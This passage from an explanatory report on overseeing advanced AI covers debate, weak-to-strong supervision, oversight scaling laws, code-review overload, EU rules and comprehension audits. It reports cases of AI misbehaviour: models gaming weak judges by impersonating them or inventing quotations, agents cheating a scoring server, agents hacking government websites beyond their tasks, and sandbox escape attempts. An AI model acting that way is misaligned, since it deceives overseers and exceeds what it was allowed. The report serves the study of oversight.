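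Landemore's first stage has the same weakness on a far larger scale, because hundreds of millions of people would discuss the future of AI with AI products made by the companies whose future was at stake. Organisers could limit the AI to timekeeping and transcripts, as Taiwan largely did. If members needed its help to understand the evidence, the organisers could limit its replies to human speed and length, publish its instructions and let outsiders test whether it favoured one side. Velez and colleagues think such audits could detect politicised answers, because a chatbot can persuade people only through what it writes. An auditor would still have to judge which of the chatbot's arguments were misleading, and the chatbot might be better than the auditor at answering questions about the safety of advanced AI.

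## Can a weaker judge check a stronger system?

Any body that oversees an AGI project, from a company board to a citizens' assembly, may have to judge work by a system more capable than its members. How hard that is depends on the task and on the capability gap, meaning how much better the system is than its overseer at that task. Researchers in scalable oversight look for methods that let weaker overseers supervise stronger systems, often with help from AI. They start from the observation that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it.

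### Checking 17 million lines

Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm with one multiplication that they are 89 and 97. Most computer scientists believe that for many kinds of problem, the difference in effort between finding an answer and checking it becomes enormous as the problems get larger, though nobody has proved it.

Mathematical proofs are the most extreme example of the difference. On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. He found the proof working with Claude and, instead of a paper, published a four-page note and source code for Lean, a system in which a computer can check proofs (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).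 According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The code has 17 million lines, which would take a person about 590 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day.

Lean's users certified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

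- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same output.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

None of these checkers could have discovered the proof. They apply fixed rules of logic one step at a time, so the author's cleverness and any intent to deceive make no difference. The people involved had to agree on what the theorem states, but they didn't have to follow the proof.

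They also didn't learn why the hypothesis is true. In August, after Claude obtained an earlier result in the same area of mathematics, Anthropic had two of its mathematicians study the work to understand it, while another employee and Claude wrote a version for Lean. An overseer who only needs to know whether a result is correct can skip the mathematicians' study.

### Work that has no proof checker

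A proof checker needs a precise statement to check. An engineer can state precisely that a program must never open a certain file, and a machine can then check a proof that it never does. Nobody knows how to state "this model is safe to release" that precisely.

Strategy is harder to check because the evidence is late and incomplete. Suppose an AI system advises a company to spend a year on one approach to alignment and drop another. By the time the company sees how the chosen approach turned out, it may have built the next model, and it will never see how the other approach would have done. Good plans can also fail through bad luck. Research direction, the part of the work that people at Anthropic still mostly do themselves, is hard to check for the same reasons.

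An overseer can sometimes check whether a model's statement is true, but this doesn't establish that the model is honest, which requires it to report what it believes. A model that tells the truth because it expects someone to check will give the same answers as an honest one until it finds a question nobody can check.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls problems that can be scored automatically "crisp" and the rest "fuzzy", and notes that alignment research involves more fuzzy problems than research on making models more capable. If so, AI will tend to speed up capabilities research, which creates the danger, before it speeds up the alignment research that reduces it, because developers can train models most easily on tasks they can score.

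### How debate is supposed to work

One way to judge work that is hard to evaluate is to have a second AI attack it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

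"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person asking where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters have narrowed a large question to a small one the judge can settle, and the judge didn't have to think of the passport problem or know how to solve it. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

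Irving and colleagues support this with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, which in practice usually means it is fast. The class PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. That includes perfect play in many board games, as long as the number of turns is limited. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge who will always reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. Alice can win a debate about a question *q* when

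∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

A winning strategy for Alice in the debate means that she has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further answer, and so on until the judge *H* decides in her favour. Through such a debate, a judge who can make only quick, simple checks could get correct answers to questions that the judge would need longer than the age of the universe to work out alone.

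Counting primes shows how a debate can let a weaker judge check a stronger system. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26. She must then state how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers have to add up to 26, so at least one is false, and Bob points to it. She splits that half again, and after at most seven splits she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge checks that 91 is 7 × 13, and Alice loses. For all numbers of up to 100 digits, the debate would need about 333 splits, and the judge would still only have to check the sums and test whether one number is prime.

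The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The debaters need practically unlimited computing power, because Bob has to know the true count in every range, which no computer could work out for 100-digit numbers. They also have to play perfectly, although training may never produce perfect players. The judge must follow a simple procedure without error, but people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. The question must also break down into small points that the judge can settle, and it is far from obvious that questions about a research strategy do. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results only as analogies.

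"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment in which the judge was a program that recognises handwritten digits from a few pixels. Given six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters each revealed three pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. This is encouraging, but neither debater could lie about a pixel.

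### Arguments too tangled to refute

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses debate's need for unrealistic computing power. In its version, an honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps even if a dishonest opponent uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. For a large piece of software, that would mean documentation detailed enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

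Debates that split a question into parts require less writing, but a dishonest debater can exploit the splitting. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with a hundred difficult claims, arranged so that neither she nor Bob can tell which one is wrong. Bob may know that the conclusion is false, but he loses because he must identify the error and can't. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in experiments reported in 2020.

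In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) address this problem by changing who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give a probability that each claim is true. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice makes her argument so tangled that she can't find the flaw either, she can't show that Bob's doubts are misplaced, and he wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can on average beat a dishonest Alice using computation comparable to hers.

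Some true arguments also lose. If a correct argument has 100 independent steps, all of which must hold, and Bob gives each a probability of 99%, the probability that they all hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To defend her argument, Alice would have to show that one of his figures should be 100% instead of 99%, which may be impossible. The method guarantees a win for an honest Alice only when her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts make little difference to the conclusion. A case for a program's safety that rests on many overlapping tests could be stable, but a long chain of reasoning in which every step matters is not.

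Rejecting sound arguments is a safer mistake than accepting false ones, but it limits what the overseer can approve. An AI company that had to wait for a stable argument before each decision might wait a long time, and a less careful rival would go ahead without one.

The first version of the theorem also had an error. It defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and the main proof didn't work. The specialists who wrote it missed the flaw, even though their paper was about how to check difficult arguments. Three researchers who later joined the project found the mistake and fixed it in a revision dated July 2026.

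### What happened when people tried it

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 that tested debate by giving the debaters a passage the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped in this setting. The advantage shrank when judges could read the passage themselves, so debaters may have helped mostly by quoting the right lines. The same year, a team at Google DeepMind tested weaker AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic, with nothing hidden from the judges, and found small gains or none.

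Most of these experiments compared debate with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Anyone who asks a chatbot for advice is in roughly the judge's position. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than they were with a debate. When people played the consultant, they caused many of the judges' mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence.

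Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They measured the judge's performance on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers.

| Task | Stronger model and weaker judge | Problems each solves alone | Change from adding a critic |
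|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 points |

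Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain where debate helped, since the top two rows have almost the same gap but only one shows a gain. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests testing whether an AI critic can identify right answers more reliably than the judge before anyone relies on it.

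Debate has helped human judges more than some AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 507 people on scientific subjects few of them knew well. About half started with a false belief about the subject. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser produced no improvement. Human panels that used weighted voting improved from 45.8% to 65.3%. The results for AI judges were mixed. In one test, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse.

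Each question had only two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. A regulator who decided cases as accurately as these individuals would still get about two in five wrong. Style can also sway human judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a study of 369 people, found that changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

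### Training with a weaker judge

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train models. Training with a judge is harder than having one assess finished answers, because the model gets thousands of chances to find the judge's errors. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to earn high scores by exploiting those errors.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, and its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time.

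In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that earned reward by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy held up. Its peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on correct answers. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without correct answers to check against wouldn't know when to stop training.

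But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited their length. They think that without such restrictions, training will probably produce a critic that fools the judge by default. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Giving the first model a chance to reply restored most of the lost accuracy. The result is still the best evidence that debate can improve training with a weaker judge, though only on problems with a definite answer.

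### Can a weak teacher train a strong student?

Another approach relies on what the stronger model has already learned. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a weak model could stand in for human supervisors of a much stronger one. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a strong model on those labels, including the incorrect ones. The strong model could have copied the mistakes, but the researchers hoped it could already do the task and needed the labels only to identify which task was required.

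They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (*student* − *weak*) / (*ceiling* − *weak*).

Here *weak* is the teacher's accuracy, *student* is the accuracy of the strong model that learned from the teacher, and *ceiling* is the accuracy of the same strong model trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. If the student scores 76%, it has recovered 80% of the gap.

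When a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged confident predictions, which let it disagree with its teacher. But the method did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to what developers need because they use such predictions to train their assistants.

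Applying the same formula to the Gemini result shows that the percentage of the gap recovered depends on the starting point. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered about 45%, measured from the model trained without a critic: (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45. Burns and colleagues would use the weak judge's own score as the starting point, which was 66.7%. Measured from there, training without a critic recovered 56% of the gap and debate recovered 76%.

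Later research suggests that weak supervision becomes less effective as the gap between supervisor and student widens. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a teacher with 7 billion parameters improved a 7-billion-parameter student considerably more than a teacher with 1.5 billion did. This result covers one training method and a narrow range of model sizes, but humans overseeing superintelligence would face a wide gap, where the trend suggests supervision is less effective.

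In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI to follow up on the 2023 work. Two people first spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a test about chatbot answers and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents then worked in parallel for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code. However, the study's models were small, and a top-performing method produced no significant gain when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems.

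The agents also looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it bypassed the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. It could do so because people still understood the agents' methods, but it warns that future methods might be much harder to interpret.

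Calculating the score requires correct answers, because the ceiling is unknown without them. The agents could improve so quickly because a server gave them a score after each attempt, showing how much of the gap they had recovered. No server could do this when no human knows the answer, which is the case scalable oversight is meant for. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit. Its AI researchers reduced faults that existing tests can measure, and the results may not carry over to open-ended research.

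### Oversight ratings and chains of overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the capability gap grows. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to get past it, and gave each model a separate rating for each role. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If the overseer has rating *E*ₒ and the system has rating *E*ₛ, the overseer wins with probability

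*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₛ − *E*ₒ)/400)).

When the ratings are equal, each side has a 50% chance of winning. An overseer rated 400 points higher wins about 91% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9%.

They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by a public site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until it is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and finally level off when there is nothing more to gain. The slope can differ between overseers and the systems they oversee. If overseers improve faster, oversight gets easier as both become more capable.

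From these lines they estimated how often oversight would succeed when the system was 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Most of debate's apparent lead comes from the fact that a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Debate is promising in one respect, because on most of the question sets, stronger judges were right more often and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them.

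The estimates already allow for a chain of overseers. Instead of having people check a far stronger system directly, developers could have a trusted model check one slightly more capable than itself, then use that one to check the next. Each step is easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose overseers and systems improve at the same rate, and an overseer has an advantage of *A* points when the two sides are equally capable. If the total gap is *D* and the chain has *n* equal steps, the chance that all of them succeed is

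*P* = [1 / (1 + 10^(−(*A* − *D*/*n*)/400))]^*n*.

With an advantage of 400 points and a total gap of 400, the results are:

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 40 | 89% | 31% |

Two steps work better than one, but beyond two, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps between steps. The best chain still fails 42% of the time. The overseer would need an advantage of about 1,120 points to reduce that to 1% across the same overall gap, so developers would gain far more from making the game easier for the overseer than from adding steps.

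The risk also grows if developers repeat the process for each new generation of models. With a 42% chance of failure each time, the chance of three successes in a row is 19%. With a 1% chance of failure each time, the chance of three successes is 97%.

These figures are estimates from simple games in which the researchers told the models to act as adversaries instead of training them to. The researchers tested only single steps, but in a real chain the outcome of one step could affect the next. The ratings come from models available in early 2025, which are well behind today's. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the actual danger, but the same arithmetic for chains would apply to better estimates.

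### How far the results reach

The capability gap hardly matters when work comes with a formal proof, because a proof checker such as Lean would apply the same rules to a superintelligent system's proof as to any other. An overseer could therefore require proofs wherever people can state precisely what they want, for example in the software that isolates a model from outside networks. People would still have to check that the formal statement captures what they meant and that the real machine behaves as the proof assumes.

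Applying these results to larger gaps in ability requires extrapolation, because the judge and the stronger system in these experiments were usually a generation or less apart, or one was a smaller version of the other. Kenton and colleagues point out that their two models had similar designs and training data, and that the gap between people and a superhuman system might cause different kinds of failure. They add that this may matter less if each generation of AI judges the next. People would still have to do the first checks, and the later ones would be only as trustworthy as those.

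Optimists can reply that debate doesn't require the judge to keep up with the debaters, because critics improve along with the systems they check, and a superintelligent critic could find flaws that no person would notice. But the critic still has to explain those flaws to the judge, and its opponent will be just as good at explaining them away. Two copies of one model might also cooperate to deceive the judge, a possibility that Engels and colleagues left out of their study. Debate's reliability depends on whether the truth becomes easier or harder to defend as both debaters become more capable than the judge, and the evidence so far supports neither answer with any confidence.

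Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that no one has documented a frontier AI company using these methods in production.

A better experiment would have the same group of people judge debaters from several generations of models, from 2023 to the strongest available now, so that the gap in ability between judges and debaters widens. The questions should be fuzzy but have answers that the researchers know and the judges don't, such as which of two research proposals succeeded when the results are still unpublished. The researchers should also train some debaters to win by any means and others to hide a particular goal, since telling a model to misbehave is a much milder test.

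If judges became less accurate as the debaters improved, that would be strong evidence for doubting that anyone can oversee superintelligence, and the case for stopping development first would be much stronger. If accuracy held steady or rose, boards, regulators and government projects would have better reason to rely on AI critics. But this would be less conclusive than a decline in accuracy, because the trend might not hold between today's models and superintelligence.

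## How people oversee advanced AI in practice

Debate and AI-assisted judging may one day let people check systems that know more than they do. Today's reviewers mostly have a simpler problem. They can't read everything they are supposed to check. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

### What a reviewer needs

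In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when they see a risk. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. In one of their examples, a senior radiologist audits the results of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The radiologist needs to see the scan as well as the tool's score, and needs enough time to study the scan. The hospital must also let the radiologist overrule the tool, and the correction has to reach the treating doctor before the doctor acts.

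AI agents that write code or run experiments make each of these conditions harder to meet.

| What review needs | Effect of speed | Effect of volume | Effect of over-trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable evidence | Reviewers get a summary because the full record is too long to read in time | Routine entries bury the important ones | Reviewers read the AI's account of its work instead of the work |
| Time | The next step begins before the review ends | Each item gets fewer minutes | Managers cut review hours because errors seem rare |
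| Authority | Every objection holds up a fast-moving project | Reviewers can't justify an objection to work they have only skimmed | Colleagues expect a special reason for overruling the machine |
| A way to change the outcome | The agent has already acted | Later work already depends on the mistake | People lose the skill to take over |

### Over-trust in automation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested it in 2023 by having 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, which is when a hospital would need them to catch the error, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

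In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. This suggests that people reviewing systems more capable than themselves could make the results worse, because they will sometimes overrule correct answers. But most of these experiments measured average accuracy, and a safety reviewer who makes many small mistakes may still be worth having if they catch one disaster.

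Using AI can also leave people less able to review its work. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a randomised experiment with 52 mostly junior software engineers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The experiment covered one short task, so it can't show what happens to experienced researchers over several years.

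### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for other trends by using colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Output per developer approached the target after ten months. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

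Pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. Approvals without comment also doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more of the changes than people did.

Yet developers did not have to reverse or repair a larger share of changes afterwards. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch. Or people may have found fewer faults because they were looking less closely, since nobody reverses a change until somebody notices the problem. This company sells customer-support software, so its customers will complain about many of the faults, but a subtle flaw in an AI model's training may produce no complaints.

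Reviewers elsewhere describe similar pressure. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who answered, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards broader matters such as design and intent, where human judgement may be most useful. But developers also reported fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, and those who used AI to help with reviews did not find it easier to keep up. Only 9% of those invited took part, so the survey may overrepresent people with strong opinions.

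Organisations differ on whether humans should review code. Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code. Debian, which maintains a free operating system, requires a human to review every change.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same pressure in open-source AI projects run by 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. A second person still reviewed about 80% of ordinary changes, but reviewers wrote far fewer comments per thousand lines. The rate fell to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest.

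These figures are roughly what would result if people kept making the same number of comments while the code nearly tripled, which would reduce comments per line to about 35% of their old level. Fewer comments can also mean cleaner code, so the number of comments is only an indirect measure of attention.

According to Bodkin and colleagues, no frontier developer publishes comparable figures on how well its staff understand AI-written work. Some employees, though, have described how their work has changed. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

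### A reviewer with eight hours a week

The median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours and needs 24 minutes for each change, which is enough for 20 changes a week. One change in 20 has a serious flaw, and the reviewer notices 60% of the flaws in the changes they read. If *H* is the reviewer's hours, *V* the number of changes and *t* the hours each one takes, the share left unread is

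1 − *H* / (*V* × *t*).

If AI output then doubles every six months while the reviewer's hours stay the same, the results are:

| Months | Changes per week | Changes read | Share unread | Flawed changes that get through each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0% | 0.4 |
| 6 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 1.4 |
| 12 | 80 | 20 | 75% | 3.4 |
| 18 | 160 | 20 | 88% | 7.4 |
| 24 | 320 | 20 | 94% | 15.4 |

Output grows 16-fold in two years, but the number of flawed changes that get through grows almost 40-fold, because the reviewer caught most of them at the start. Reading everything more quickly would not solve this, because after 18 months each change would get only three minutes. A tool that halved the time needed for a proper check would delay the problem by only six months.

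The same formula gives a rough estimate for the company that He and colleagues studied, where the number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times. If each reviewer had kept the same hours and spent as long on each change as before, 52% of changes would have gone unread. Silent approvals rose, which suggests that many reviewers instead spent less time on each change.

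### The EU's human-oversight article

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people for loans. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, notice when something goes wrong, overrule the system and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it.

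Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that a supplier can meet its duty to design for oversight partly by telling its customer what measures to take, but Article 26 does not clearly require the customer to take them. It does require the customer to assign oversight to competent people with training and authority, to monitor the system, and to suspend it if serious risks appear. A bank could name a qualified reviewer, send that person 2,000 loan decisions a day, with about 14 seconds for each, and argue that it had complied.

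Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real way to do it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person takes the blame and so protects the company and the system's reputation. Ben Green studied 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do the checking expected of them.

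Naming a reviewer can still help. Bodkin and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully and showed less automation bias. The EU's rule would be stronger if it also limited how many decisions one person may review, or required companies to test whether their reviewers catch errors.

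Another reason Article 14 suits AI agents badly, Gardhouse and colleagues explain, is that it assumes a person can follow the system's behaviour as it happens and stop it safely. Agents can act faster than anyone can follow, and some of their actions are irreversible. Article 14's duties will not start until August 2028 for some types of high-risk system, eight months after the rest. AI research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would probably not apply to a model that designs its own successor inside a company.

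### The incidents of September 2026

In September 2026, outsiders helped OpenAI discover what its agents had been doing on the internet. The company had disclosed in July that its models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, and was still reviewing how its agents had used the internet during training and testing.

*Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 24 September 2026) described attacks that outside researchers had found and OpenAI had not disclosed. The targets included Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico. The researchers' evidence suggested that some agents might still have been active that month.

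OpenAI announced the next day that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and with US Census Bureau data. According to MPR News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026), the company found that the agents had accessed only public information and saw no sign that they had used SEC credentials or changed anything. The research group Transluce reported the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. Transluce had found the evidence on the open web and alerted the company.

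Transluce published a fuller account on 30 September, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). It also reported a failed attempt against Library and Archives Canada, and aggressive use of sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and five states. Transluce found no case in which an agent had obtained information that wasn't already public, and it could not clearly attribute some of the activity to OpenAI.

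So the known harm to these government sites was small. OpenAI said that most of the activity it had reviewed came from routine research tasks, in which agents consulted public pages to answer questions. But OpenAI was much better placed than outsiders to know what its agents had done, yet it learned some of the details from people who could see only the traces the agents had left on public websites. Altman admitted that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

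The problem extended beyond OpenAI. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. According to her anonymous sources, that total included failed attempts and tests in which companies had deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm.

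Large totals are also unsurprising when companies run hundreds of thousands of tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its secure testing environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts.

Investigators can still examine this many incidents if each case is simple. Fifty people could examine 30,000 incidents in about two months if each took half an hour. If each took a full day, they would need more than two years, and the models would have changed several times by then.

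OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards and better alignment. It began notifying the organisations its agents might have affected. It also published six reports of worrying behaviour and a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases. Anthropic commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine how Anthropic's models behaved.

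The framework filled a gap in how companies report misalignment. SiliconANGLE reported in early September that OpenAI had seen its agents' activity on a wiki as another example of misalignment it had already documented. Companies have established procedures for security breaches, but OpenAI acknowledged that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment that might not look like a breach. A reviewer could therefore notice the behaviour and file it as a research finding without anyone warning the people affected.

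OpenAI's pause suggests that its managers had the authority to stop training and were willing to use it. But they had lacked timely information. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The case could establish how closely a developer must monitor its models during testing.

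### Comprehension audits

With better monitoring, staff can see what an agent did, but they also need to understand the work it produces. In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed "comprehension audits", which would stop a piece of research if the people responsible for it could not explain it. External audits usually examine a company's models, documents and procedures rather than its staff's understanding.

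Independent auditors would choose a contribution, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and study it without telling the team. They would then call the team at short notice to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to a doctoral thesis defence. Team members could use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or produce answers. Auditors would look for evidence that the team had understood the work when it approved it, since people could otherwise pass by studying the night before.

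The standard depends on what people can reasonably know:

- For the design, the behaviour of the software and the research process, at least one team member must have a thorough understanding.
- For the findings and the analysis of results, the team needs good familiarity.
- Nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field as a whole understands.

After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team had closed the gap. After repeated failures, the unit would temporarily lose its right to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. A company that let AI take over research faster than its staff could follow would therefore have to slow down.

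The auditors would only need to examine a sample. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would find at least one failure with 99% probability. Reaching the same probability would take 90 audits if 5% would fail, and 459 if 1% would. Random sampling is therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding, but it could easily miss a single badly understood change that causes a disaster. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors also choose contributions that show signs of trouble, such as a lack of human review.

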